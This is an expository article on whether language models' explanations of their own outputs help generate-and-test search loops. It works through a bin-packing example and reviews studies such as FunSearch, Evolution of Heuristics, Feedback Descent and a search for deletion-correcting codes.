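# Language models' explanations of their own outputs as feedback in iterative search, and how reliable they are

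## The loop, the explanation, and three ways it can be reliable

A generate-and-test loop is a search procedure in which one component proposes candidates, another scores them, and the scores shape the next proposals. The candidates may be computer programs, prompts or answers to a question. The scoring component, called the evaluator, may be a unit test, a simulator, a set of labelled examples or another model. In recent years the proposing component has often been a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a passage. Such a model can write a program and also explain why it should work. Many loops include that explanation in the next prompt, the text the model responds to. A *rationale* is text in which a model gives a reason why a candidate works, why it fails, or why the model chose it. A model's rationale for its own output is a *self-explanation*.

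### Once round the loop

Online bin packing is a convenient small example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used this problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Each candidate was a short function that took the size of the arriving item and the free space in every bin, and returned a priority for each bin. The item went to the bin with the highest priority. Their system, FunSearch, searched for better functions of this kind, and Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) did too in *Evolution of Heuristics*.

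Suppose that a bin holds 150 units, that items measure between 20 and 100, and that the test stream is 90, 50, 60, 100. The model's first candidate is best fit, a standard rule that long predates language models. It takes one line of code, which sets a bin's priority to the item's size minus the bin's free space, so each item goes into the fullest bin that has room for it. The 90 goes into the first bin and leaves 60 free. The 50 goes into the same bin and leaves 10, which is too little for any later item. The 60 goes into a second bin and leaves 90, so the 100 needs a third. Two bins could have held everything, with the 90 and 60 in one and the 50 and 100 in the other. An evaluator that divides the smallest possible number of bins by the number the rule used returns 2/3, or 0.67.

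The model also attached a sentence to the rule when it proposed it. The next prompt looks roughly like this:

```
Write a rule that gives each bin a priority for the arriving item.
Bins hold 150. Items measure 20 to 100. Use as few bins as possible.
```

Earlier rule:  priority = item - space
Score:         0.67
Explanation:   Putting each item where it fits most snugly
               wastes the least space.

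Write a better rule, and one sentence on why it should work.
```

The model replies with a new rule that sets each bin's priority by the gap the item would leave. A gap of 5 or less gives the bin a high priority, a gap of 20 or more gives it an ordinary one, and anything in between gives it a lower priority than an empty bin. Ties go to the earliest bin. The new sentence is "A gap smaller than the smallest item is dead space, so leave almost nothing or leave room for another item." This time the rule puts the 50 in a second bin instead of the first. The 60 then fills the first bin exactly, the 100 fills the second, and the score is 1.00. The next prompt includes the rule, the score and the sentence.

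Four items are too few to show which rule is better. If the last one were 90 instead of 100, best fit would need two bins and the new rule three. Real evaluators use far more data. For items in this size range, FunSearch developed its rule on 20 streams of 120 items each, according to *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025).

Loops differ in what they send back to the model, and not all of them include an explanation. FunSearch did not prompt the model for one. Its prompts contained two earlier programs, ordered by score and with names ending in v0 and v1, followed by only the header of a v2 for the model to complete. *LLaMEA* (2024) describes a loop for designing optimisation algorithms, which sends back more: the selected program's full code, its mean score and the spread of that score, plus the names and scores of earlier attempts.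 In September 2026, *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) still described the usual feedback as "mostly a program and its score".

### When the model writes the explanation

Rationales differ in when the model writes them, and so in how much it has to go on.

| Kind of rationale | When the model writes it | What the model has seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer, step by step | The prompt, including any earlier candidates and scores |
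| Design description | Together with the candidate | The prompt, and the candidate too if the description comes second |
| Reflection | After the evaluator has run | The candidate and its score, an error message or a record of the run |

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a design description can influence the code in the same reply only if it comes before the code. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) points out that when the model in a search proposes first and gives its reasons afterwards, those reasons cannot have caused the proposal. They can still affect later proposals, because later prompts include them.

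A design description is in effect a forecast. The model wrote that a snug fit "wastes the least space" before the design received its score of 0.67, and nothing in the loop above corrects the description afterwards. The next prompt just prints the two together, and the model has to notice that the score casts doubt on the description.

A model writes a reflection after seeing the result, though the result may contain little information. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model attempts a task, an evaluator returns a signal that may be only pass or fail, and a model then writes down what went wrong. The loop stores the note for the next attempt and usually keeps one to three notes at a time. *ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead shows a model two programs, tells it that the second did better, and has it write a hint of fewer than 20 words, which goes into the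 next prompt along with both programs. For the packing example, a reflection might read, "Best fit put the 50 where it left 10 units that nothing could use." A model can read this off the full packing record, but if it has only the number 0.67, it has to work it out or guess.

Reasoning traces are harder to keep separate from the rest. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, count them as a form of self-explanation. But a trace also contains the model's working, which can include half-formed candidates, arithmetic and changes of direction. In the second round of a loop, it can also contain a reflection on the first, since the prompt now includes the first round's score.

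### Two questions in one "why"

Asking "why?" about the second packing rule can mean asking why the rule works or why the model produced it rather than some other rule. Why it works depends on the bins and the items, and anyone with the code and a supply of test streams can check an answer without knowing that a language model wrote the rule. Why the model produced it depends on the prompt, what the model learned during training, and the computation that ran as it wrote the code. Packing more items doesn't help answer this second question.

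One sentence can make a claim about the problem and also describe how the model reached its answer. For example, "I avoid gaps between 5 and 20 because they are dead space" is a claim about packing, but it also sounds like a report of how the model arrived at the rule. If the model did arrive at it by working out which gaps a later item could fill, the sentence is true in both senses. However, the sentence would read the same if the model had arrived at the rule some other way.

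The distinction is older than the current models. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates a justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good, from an account of how the decision was made. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) is about justifications, since it treats an explanation as whatever a person would answer when asked why a data point has its label. A similar distinction applies to methods that give each input a numerical share in a prediction, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether these methods should be true to the model or to the data depends on the application.

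*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses this distinction to defend language models against the complaint that they cannot explain themselves. It argues that the complaint applies the wrong standard, because it demands a trace of internal activations when the model's explanations give reasons at the level of content. This defense is fair but incomplete. A model's statement about itself often reads as a report of its internal process, and a reader who takes it as one may form a false belief about the model.

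### Faithful, correct, useful and plausible

A rationale can be reliable in three ways. It is *faithful* if it describes what led the model to its output, *correct* if it identifies what makes the candidate succeed or fail, and *useful* if it makes the next candidates better than they would have been without it. A rationale is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, but this doesn't make it reliable, since a plausible rationale may be neither faithful nor correct.

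The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations follows Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which adds two cautions. First, people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers' approval of an explanation measures its plausibility. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process behind the output, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the process diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

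Explanations can also be correct to different degrees. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave their own explanation for the success of FunSearch's packing rules: the rules use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and so avoid small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez accept this but add two conditions. Few items can be small enough to fit the gaps, and the stream must be long, because a rule that holds bins open needs later items to close them. With fewer than about 90 items, best fit does better on average than the FunSearch rule they examined, so the explanation is a poor guide to performance on short streams even though it accounts well for success on long ones.

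The correct reason also isn't always visible in the code. Herrmann and Pallez studied a second FunSearch rule, for a different spread of item sizes, which in practice tends to avoid leaving gaps of less than about 20. That number doesn't appear in the program. They found it by comparing the rule's choices, item by item, with those of a simpler rule, a comparison that a model writing a design description has not made.

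Judging whether rationales are useful requires comparing searches with and without them. A search that carries rationales from round to round may improve steadily, but it might have improved just as fast without them.

### How the properties come apart

If the model's training text included a published FunSearch program with similar thresholds, and the model reproduced it from memory, the second packing rule's sentence about dead space would still be correct, at least on long streams. But it would be unfaithful, because it describes a deduction that never took place.

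A rationale can be faithful and still wrong about the task. Suppose the computation that produced the rule did depend on an assumption about the stream, and the model gives that assumption as its rationale: "Large items come last, so keep room for them." Item sizes in these test streams are independent random draws, so large items are as likely to come first as last. The rule scores well for some other reason, which played no part in how the model produced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about ordinary predictions, where a model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it.

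A wrong rationale can also help. Suppose the model writes, "No item is smaller than 24, so a gap of 20 is as useless as a gap of 10." The smallest item is actually 20. But a model that reads this sentence in the next round may well raise the upper threshold from 20 to 24, and thresholds of 5 and 24 are the best pair that Herrmann and Pallez found for this problem. The higher threshold probably works because small items are rare. If whole-number sizes from 20 to 100 are equally likely, only about one item in twenty will fit into a gap of 23, and most such gaps stay empty. A rationale can also be true without helping the search. "The rule does well because few items are small" is correct, but it gives the model nothing to change, since the model can't control the item sizes.

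Jacovi and Goldberg invent a starker case, in which a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights carry no information about how the system reached its answer. The most plausible-sounding sentence in the packing example is probably the first, which says that snug fits waste the least space. It is true of each item taken singly, but following it over a long stream of items leads to worse packing.

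Which of these properties does a loop need, and which do models' rationales have? The evaluator complicates the first question, because a false rationale cannot raise the score of a bad rule. Usefulness may therefore matter more to the search than truth. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They are thinking mainly of people such as doctors, who weigh a model's advice and have no comparable test to run afterwards, and their warning may not carry over to a search that scores every proposal. Even there, each candidate that a misleading rationale prompts uses an evaluation that could have gone to a better idea. The evaluator also scores only the rule, so a person who reads the rationales after the search to learn why the winning rule won is relying on untested explanations.

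## What an explanation can add to a score

In the packing example, best fit scored 0.67 on a stream of four items. That score ranks the rule below one that scores 1.00 but doesn't show what to change, because it would have been the same whichever placement had caused the extra bin. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, this difficulty is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem in language models, covers how to determine which words, reasoning steps or tool calls were responsible for a result when the only feedback is a reward at the end. The problem gets harder as the work gets longer, and a model that acts in an environment may take 100 turns before it receives any reward.

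### From a number to a repair

A rationale can identify which part of a solution led to its score. "Best fit put the 50 where it left 10 units that nothing could use" traces the extra bin to one placement. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculated how much such information can help in an idealised case in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. A solver has to find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, choosing each from S possibilities, and gets feedback after every attempt. They measured difficulty as the length of the longest run of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones.

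| Feedback after each attempt | Order of difficulty | With 4 steps and 10 options for each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 4 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The last column ignores constant factors. With only pass-or-fail feedback, the solver has to search through whole sequences. If the feedback identifies the first mistake, the solver can work out the sequence one step at a time. But in this theory the feedback comes from an environment that already has the answer. A model that explains its own failed candidate has to infer which step went wrong, and may be mistaken.

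Some experimental support comes from robotics. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions, the short programs that compute how well a simulated robot is doing while it trains. A reward function adds up several components, such as one for rotation and one for distance. Ma and colleagues argue that the final task score "lacks in credit assignment", so their loop also fed back each component's value at intervals during training. When they fed back only the task score, the average normalised result fell by 28.6%. However, a script compiled the component values, and GPT-4 drew its own conclusions from them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for feeding back detailed measurements, but only indirect evidence for feeding back a model's explanation of them.

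*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that criticism of a single part can identify a defect without showing how that defect affects the quality of the whole. A search loop therefore still needs the score.

A rationale can also bring in background knowledge. If a program fails only on the last element of each list, an experienced programmer will suspect an off-by-one error, where a loop stops one step too early. The test results show only the failures. The programmer recognizes the likely cause from having seen many programs, and a language model's training text contains a great many. Once the model has written the suspicion down, the next proposal can build on it. A rationale can compress results too. Fifty rounds of code and scores may not fit in a prompt, but "rules that leave gaps of 5 to 20 have lost every time" fits on one line.

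Finally, a rationale can suggest which way to change an output. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coffee. Someone who is told "This coffee is too hot for me" knows to make it cooler. A complaint that the temperature isn't quite right identifies the attribute to change but not the direction. It is still more useful than a rating alone, since the coffee's acidity, roast and sweetness could also be adjusted.

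In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ten steps to find the lowest point of a mathematical function of two variables. Both models searched better when they received the function's slope at each guess as well as its value. In another condition, a second call to the same model replaced the slope with written advice based on the past guesses and their values. This advice helped, but less than the true slope did. The models are old and the advice required an extra model call, but the result suggests that advice can improve a search even when it draws only on information the model already has.

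### Usable information

Suppose a model computes a rationale from a candidate program, its score and its execution record. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, the rationale can't carry more information about the program's fault than those inputs do. Rewording a test log, for example, doesn't add a test result. The theorem therefore seems to rule out any benefit from the rationale.

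The model's own knowledge complicates this, since it isn't part of X. But if the same model writes the rationale and the next candidate, that knowledge was already in the loop. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) addresses the similar question of how models improve by training on outputs they have judged themselves. This training cannot create information that the model lacks, so the paper treats any gain as computational, arising because the model has knowledge that is hard to extract and is often better at checking an answer than at producing one. New information does enter the loop if a different model writes the rationale, or if the model writing it looks something up or runs another test.

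The theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. In the classical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. They are worthless to an ordinary reader until someone decrypts them, even though decryption adds no new observations of the enemy.

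Their measure, *V-information*, is defined relative to a reader, with V as the set of prediction rules the reader can use. A rule f takes x and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true answer y, which is 0 bits if that probability was 1 and 1 bit if it was 1/2.

```
H_V(Y | X)  =  lowest average of  -log2 f[x](y)  that any rule f in V achieves
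I_V(X → Y)  =  H_V(Y | nothing)  -  H_V(Y | X)
```

V-information is how much seeing X improves the reader's best predictions of Y. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, and processing X cannot increase it. With a smaller V, processing can increase it, as decryption does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea using the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules and self-play alone. By classical measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules already determined everything.

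A rationale can be useful even if it adds no new information, because it can put existing information in a form the reader can use. How useful it is depends on the reader. A one-line summary helps a model that couldn't take in the full log, but it may leave out information that a more capable reader would have found there.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is an example of this second case. It searches for better harnesses, the code around a model that controls what information the model stores, retrieves and sees. A coding agent, which is a model that can open and search files, proposes the harnesses. On a text-classification task, the agent always had the code and scores of earlier harnesses. With only these, its median harness reached 34.6% accuracy. When it also got summaries written by a model, the median was 34.9% and the best harness was slightly worse than without them.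 The median rose to 50.0% when the agent instead had access to the raw execution records, which contained useful detail that the summaries had lost.

Some rationales would add nothing for any reader. For example, "This rule scored 0.67 because it used more bins than necessary" only restates the score. *REV* (2022) uses V-information to detect such rationales by measuring what a rationale adds beyond what the reader could already get from the question and answer.

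### Ten possible faults

A small calculation shows how accurate a rationale has to be to be useful. Suppose a program has exactly one of ten equally likely faults. Each fault has its own repair, and only the right one passes the evaluator. Trying the repairs in random order takes between one and ten attempts, 5.5 on average.

Now suppose that a model reads the execution record and names a fault, and that it is right 70% of the time. The loop tries the repair for that fault first. If it fails, nine repairs remain, and trying them in random order takes 5 more attempts on average, or 6 in all. The expected number of attempts is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, compared with 5.5 without the diagnosis. The diagnosis saves three evaluations on average, even though it is wrong 30% of the time and is based on a record that the loop already had.

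For a diagnosis with accuracy p, the average is 6 − 5p. At 10% accuracy the average is 5.5, the same as for random order, so the diagnosis adds nothing. A diagnosis that is always wrong raises the average to 6. If it were known to be always wrong, the loop could try the named repair last, which would lower the average to 5.

In the same example, ten equally likely faults amount to 3.32 bits of uncertainty. If the wrong diagnoses are spread evenly over the other nine faults, a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time removes 1.49 bits on average, and one that is right 10% of the time removes none. For a reader who trusts it to the right degree, the 70% diagnosis is worth 2.8 bits when it is right and minus 1.6 bits when it is wrong. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), restating the theory, explains that a negative value for a single case means the reader would have predicted better by ignoring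 the input.

All this assumes that the loop moves on when the named repair fails. If it never abandons a wrong diagnosis, 30% of runs never succeed. The successful runs take one attempt each, so an average over only those runs would hide the failures. Repeating a failed repair a limited number of times does less harm. A loop that tries the named repair three times before moving on needs 3.1 attempts on average.

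### Feedback Descent

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, built a whole search around written feedback. The method works on anything that can take the form of text, including drawings written as code. One of their tasks was to draw a unicorn, and a round goes like this:

1. A language model receives the best drawing so far, together with all the feedback from earlier rounds, and writes a revised version.
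2. An evaluator compares the revision with the current best. It returns a verdict on which is better and a written explanation, such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body".
3. The explanation joins the history, whether or not the revision won.
4. If the revision won, it becomes the new best. Otherwise the old one stays.

The accumulated history is the main difference from TextGrad, an earlier method based on "textual gradients", which revises only the latest version.

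For the drawings, a second model acted as judge and wrote the explanations. It compared each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times. After five rounds, the loop's drawings won 50% to 100% of comparisons, depending on subject and style, against drawings by a model that had the judge's full criteria in its prompt.

The second task was to improve prompts. A model proposed hypotheses about the inputs on which one prompt beat another, and a statistical test discarded those that the results didn't support. With Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent beat a reinforcement-learning baseline on all four benchmarks. Its results were mixed against GEPA, a specialised prompt optimiser that also uses written reflections. For example, it scored 60.00 to GEPA's 52.33 on a fact-checking benchmark, but with GPT-4.1 mini it scored 85.66 to GEPA's 94.47 on a privacy benchmark.

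The most detailed results are for molecules. The score combines a simulated estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a given protein with a measure of how drug-like it is, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.908 |
| Best of 260,155 molecules in a database, for each protein | 9.892 |
| Bayesian optimisation on molecular graphs (GP-BO) | 9.463 |
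| Genetic algorithm on molecular graphs (Graph GA) | 9.096 |
| Reinforcement learning (REINVENT) | 8.899 |
| TextGrad | 7.888 |
| Feedback Descent with only the better-or-worse verdict | 8.168 |
| Independent samples with no feedback | 8.127 |
| Feedback Descent with explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.805 |

The last three rows show that the content of the feedback mattered, since the same loop with shuffled explanations did worse than plain sampling. But this feedback came from chemistry software and databases, not from a model's opinion of its own work. It included molecular properties, details of the simulated binding and comparisons with known compounds, so the verdict-only version lost measurements along with any explanation of them. One protein also accounts for almost half of the 1.74-point gap between that version and the full method.

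In other runs, Lee and colleagues shuffled only some of the explanations. On two of the three proteins, the search did worse with 25% shuffled than with 50%, so chance probably plays a large part in individual results. The drawing and prompt tasks, where models did write the explanations, had no comparable test with the text removed.

### Feedback as a search direction

Lee and colleagues explain why written feedback is so much better than a verdict by comparing the feedback to a gradient, the direction in which a function rises most steeply. With only a verdict, a search has to try changes at random, while written feedback can suggest which change to make. This advantage grows with the number of directions in which an attempt can be changed.

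Their appendix puts this into mathematics for a smooth surface with a suitable shape. Suppose that the advice points along the true gradient on average, with strength α, and that it also has random error of relative size σ. With a well-chosen step size, each step then multiplies the expected distance below the peak by at most

```
1 - k × α² / (α² + σ²)
```

where k depends on the shape of the surface. The number of dimensions, meaning the number of separate things that could change, doesn't appear. Noise slows the climb without stopping it: if σ² is three times α², the search takes about four times as many steps as with perfect advice. Sampling N points at random and keeping the best is far slower. For a simple rounded peak in d dimensions, the expected shortfall shrinks no faster than N to the power −2/d. Halving it takes about twice as many samples in two dimensions and about a thousand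 times as many in twenty.

Lee and colleagues caution that written feedback "is not a literal gradient" and is "approximate and occasionally contradictory". They offer the proofs as motivation, with no guarantee for real text, which has no smooth surface and no fixed step size. The advantage also shrinks if each piece of advice covers only one dimension, because the number of queries then grows with the number of dimensions again.

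For self-explanations, the most important assumption is that the advice points toward better candidates on average. The proof allows for a lot of random error but doesn't cover advice that is consistently wrong. A model that misunderstands why its candidates fail may well repeat the mistake every round, and more rounds won't average it out.

### Gains that need no true content

Adding rationales to a search loop can also improve it for reasons unrelated to their content, so a fair test has to give the loop without rationales the same computation and number of attempts.

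One such reason is that a language model does more computing when it has more text to process before its answer, even if the text is meaningless. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the model Kimi K2 had to add two facts together without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting tokens were placed between the question and the answer. For DeepSeek V3, 50 dots raised accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%. The same filler had no effect when placed before the question. A design description that a model writes just before its code could help partly in this way. For a rationale stored from an earlier round, the effect may depend on its position in the prompt.

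Extra attempts can also improve results. In Reflexion, the model tries the task again after each reflection. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, two independent attempts will include at least one success 51% of the time, even if the reflection between them has no effect.

New text in the prompt can also nudge the model towards variety when it would otherwise tend to repeat itself. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that some reward functions Eureka had produced within a single round were the same idea under different names, such as "forward_velocity_reward" and "velocity_reward". The evidence is two worked examples, but the effect of repetition is easy to calculate. In the ten-fault program, a loop that picks a repair at random each time and keeps no record of what it has tried needs 10 attempts on average. A note listing the failed repairs reduces this to 5.5, even without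 a diagnosis.

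## Design descriptions stored alongside programs

FunSearch stored programs and scores but no explanations. It relied on drawing many samples, about a million, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower, better one.

In FunSearch, people explained the programs after the search had found them. One program built a set of vectors for work on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with no three in a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read its code, noticed that it handled twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and checked that the set had a matching symmetry. The explanation they had tested then helped them build much larger sets than the program had.

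### A description, a program and a score

In Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), Liu and colleagues had the model write its idea down. Each candidate consists of a description a few sentences long, a Python function and a score. The model writes the description first and the function second. The description gives the rule's main idea and may or may not say why the idea should work. Later prompts include the descriptions and code of earlier candidates, called parents, and ask for one of five things:

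| Prompt | Parents shown | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Five | Design a rule as different from them as possible |
| E2 | Five | Identify the idea they share, then build a new rule on it |
| M1 | One | Modify the rule so that it performs better |
| M2 | One | Try different parameter values |
| M3 | One | Find the redundant parts and remove them |

For online bin packing, the loop used each prompt 20 times per generation and kept the best 20 rules, old or new. Twenty generations took about 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5. Better rules were only mildly more likely to become parents, with the best of the 20 having about 1.9 times the chance of the worst. The evaluator ran only the code, so a description survived whenever its function scored well.

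Liu and colleagues tested the final rule on six sets of item streams. It beat FunSearch's rule on four, tied on one and lost on one. That is impressive for 2,000 queries, but the two systems used different models and prompts, so the comparison can't show what the descriptions contributed.

### What the EoH ablations can settle

An ablation, which removes part of a system to see what that part contributed, gives more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues ran four versions of the search three times each. The figures are the percentages of bins used above a lower bound on the number any packing would need, so smaller is better.

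| What the model reads about the parents | What it writes | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 2.92 | 1.25 | 3.53 | 2.57 |
| Descriptions | A description, then code in a separate query | 3.72 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Both | A description, then code in a separate query | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Both (full method) | A description and code in one reply | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

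Three runs per version are too few to support firm conclusions. All three runs of the full method beat all three code-only runs, but if the versions were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. The same is true of the small gap between the last two rows, and four versions allow six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one gap is due to chance. The runs in the first two rows overlap too much for their order to be meaningful.

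Pooling the rows gives stronger evidence. All six runs in which the model read both code and descriptions did at least as well as every one of the six in which it read only one of them, with two runs tied at 1.00. Chance alone would produce a split this clean about once in 460 tries. Something in the combination probably did help GPT-3.5 on this problem, though this grouping was chosen after seeing the results.

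It is harder to say what helped, because the full method differs from the code-only version in two ways. The model reads the parents' descriptions, and it also writes a new one before it codes. Writing a description first might improve the code even if the loop then deleted the description. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues would have needed to test a version in which the model reads only code but still writes a description first.

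The code-only version also looks like a weak baseline. When Liu and colleagues sampled 10,000 rules from GPT-3.5 without evolution, the average gap was 2.44%, about the same as for code-only evolution. Three runs of FunSearch, which also evolves only code, averaged 0.97% on the same kind of test, so a search can get below 1% on this problem without stored descriptions. The paper doesn't report how many queries those runs used, and they may have used far more.

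Another ablation removed most of the prompts. The variants all started with the same population, evaluated the same number of rules, and searched on streams of 5,000 items with bins of capacity 100. The table gives the gap for each variant's final rule on streams of other lengths and with larger bins.

| Variant | 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 5,000, 100 | 10,000, 100 | 1,000, 500 | 5,000, 500 | 10,000, 500 |
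|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, prompt E1 | 148.63% | 3.23% | 24.55% | 150.89% | 12.53% | 32.02% |
| Descriptions and code, E1 | 4.13% | 0.99% | 0.60% | 58.17% | 55.48% | 54.79% |
| Descriptions and code, E1 and E2 | 4.28% | 0.97% | 0.56% | 5.86% | 1.36% | 0.73% |
| Best fit, for comparison | 4.87% | 4.08% | 4.09% | 4.50% | 3.91% | 3.95% |

With E1 alone, descriptions helped at the capacity used in the search. At capacity 500, the rules found with and without descriptions were both far worse than best fit, and the code-only rule did better than the other on two of the three sets. Adding E2, the prompt that asks for the parents' shared idea, removed most of this shortfall. This suggests that what a loop asks the model to do with descriptions can matter as much as having them. But each row reports only one final rule, and a single unlucky rule could produce a number like 55%.

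### A search that descriptions made worse

Weindel and Heckel (2026) got the opposite result in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*. A deletion-correcting code is a set of bit strings that a receiver can still tell apart after some of their bits are deleted. For example, 1010 and 0101 can't both belong to a code that corrects one deletion, because deleting the first bit of 1010 or the last bit of 0101 leaves 010. Larger codes are better because they offer more possible messages.

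Weindel and Heckel adapted FunSearch to this problem. As in bin packing, each candidate is a priority function. It gives every string a number, and a fixed procedure repeatedly adds the highest-ranked string to the code and removes all the strings that conflict with it. For codes that correct two deletions, they compared four ways of prompting the model:

| Version | What the model writes before the code | What earlier examples contain |
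|---|---|---|
| Code | Nothing | Code |
| Summary | A summary of the algorithm | Code |
| Reflection | A comparison of the earlier functions, as in ReEvo | Code |
| Co-evolution | A summary of the algorithm | Code and summaries |

They ran each version three times on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, with a token budget of $120 per run. They measured how far codes fell short of the best known sizes, averaged over the 50 best groups of functions. Functions in the same group build codes of the same sizes. Co-evolution, the version closest to EoH, made the search worse at every size of Qwen3 and at all three sizes of another family, Gemma 4.

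The models also wrote far more functions that failed to run:

| Model | Failures, code only | Failures, co-evolution | Working functions per 100 replies, code only and co-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 71% | 86 and 29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 76% | 50 and 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22% | 40% | 78 and 60 |

Weindel and Heckel trace the failures to the inherited descriptions, which became "increasingly abstract over time". One begins, "Fuse multi-scale structural analysis with reinforcement learning-inspired adaptivity". A model given an example with this description attempts something equally ambitious and produces code that doesn't run.

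The evaluator offers only partial protection. It discards a grand description if the function beside it crashes. But if the model writes a grand description for a simple function that works, the function would score well and the description would be kept with it. The next model to read the pair would then try to implement the grand design described. In the terms used earlier, such a description is neither a correct account of the code's success nor useful. This is a plausible account of how the drift could build up, but nobody has tested it, for instance by limiting descriptions to operations that the code performs.

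EoH's ablation does not include the summary version, in which the model plans in words but never sees the earlier plans. Weindel and Heckel plot results for the summary and reflection versions but give no numbers, and they draw no separate conclusion about either in the text. They report harm only from co-evolution, which suggests that the harm comes more from inheriting descriptions than from writing them.

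Longer reasoning didn't help either. With Qwen3's reasoning traces switched on, runs on the same budget evaluated 1.4 to 8.7 times fewer functions, and results were no better even when compared at equal numbers of functions. In the traces, the models often considered a novel idea, rejected it as too computationally demanding or unjustified, and settled for something generic. Their functions averaged 26.9 lines, compared with 35.8 without reasoning. Stored descriptions had caused a different problem, leading the models to attempt code they couldn't write.

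One piece of human-written text seems to have helped. For the simpler problem of correcting one deletion, Weindel and Heckel added a sentence suggesting that the model consider patterns in the string and its number of ones and zeros, which a short program can compute. With that hint, the search found a function that they proved builds a famous family of codes at every length. These codes are conjectured to be the largest possible. When they instead added the code of the procedure that builds each set, no run found a function that was optimal at all the lengths in the search, so accurate information about the evaluator was evidently not enough.

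### Why the studies might disagree

The two experiments differ in almost everything except the number of runs.

| | Evolution of Heuristics | Deletion-correcting codes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Packing rules for streams of 5,000 items | Priority functions for strings of 7 to 12 bits |
| Models | GPT-3.5 | Three sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 4 |
| Budget | About 2,000 queries | $120 of tokens |
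| Prompts | Five, including one for simplifying | One kind, asking for an improved function |
| Runs | Three per version | Three per version and model |
| Result reported | Gap of the final rule | Mean gap over the 50 best groups |

The extra tokens that descriptions use probably explain little on their own. EoH's budget counts queries, so descriptions don't use any of it, while a token budget counts every word. But the description quoted above is only 20 words long, and a function of 36 lines is many times longer. Failures matter more, since Qwen3-8B produced three times as many working functions per reply without descriptions. It would help to know whether co-evolution still lost when both versions had evaluated equally many functions, but Weindel and Heckel report that check for reasoning traces and not for descriptions.

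The length of the search is a better candidate explanation. No rule in EoH can be more than 20 steps from the initial population, which leaves little time for descriptions to drift. Weindel and Heckel's runs with Qwen3-14B averaged 23 hours at about 3,500 tokens a second, which is probably more than 100,000 replies even if every reply was as long as the settings allowed. EoH's prompts may also have kept its descriptions modest, because M3 asks for simpler rules and M2 changes only the parameters.

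The task and the model could matter together. Packing rules are standard textbook material, and GPT-3.5 could presumably turn a sentence about leftover space into code. A sentence about "multi-scale structural analysis" of bit strings is much harder to implement. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) offers some support for this. It trained Qwen3-8B, the model whose failure rate rose most in the codes study, to edit plain-language descriptions of a policy and compile them into programs in a small special-purpose language. Across 252 fixed-budget searches, searching over natural language produced the highest observed fitness on held-out tests. A loop may therefore be able to use descriptions if the model can reliably implement them.

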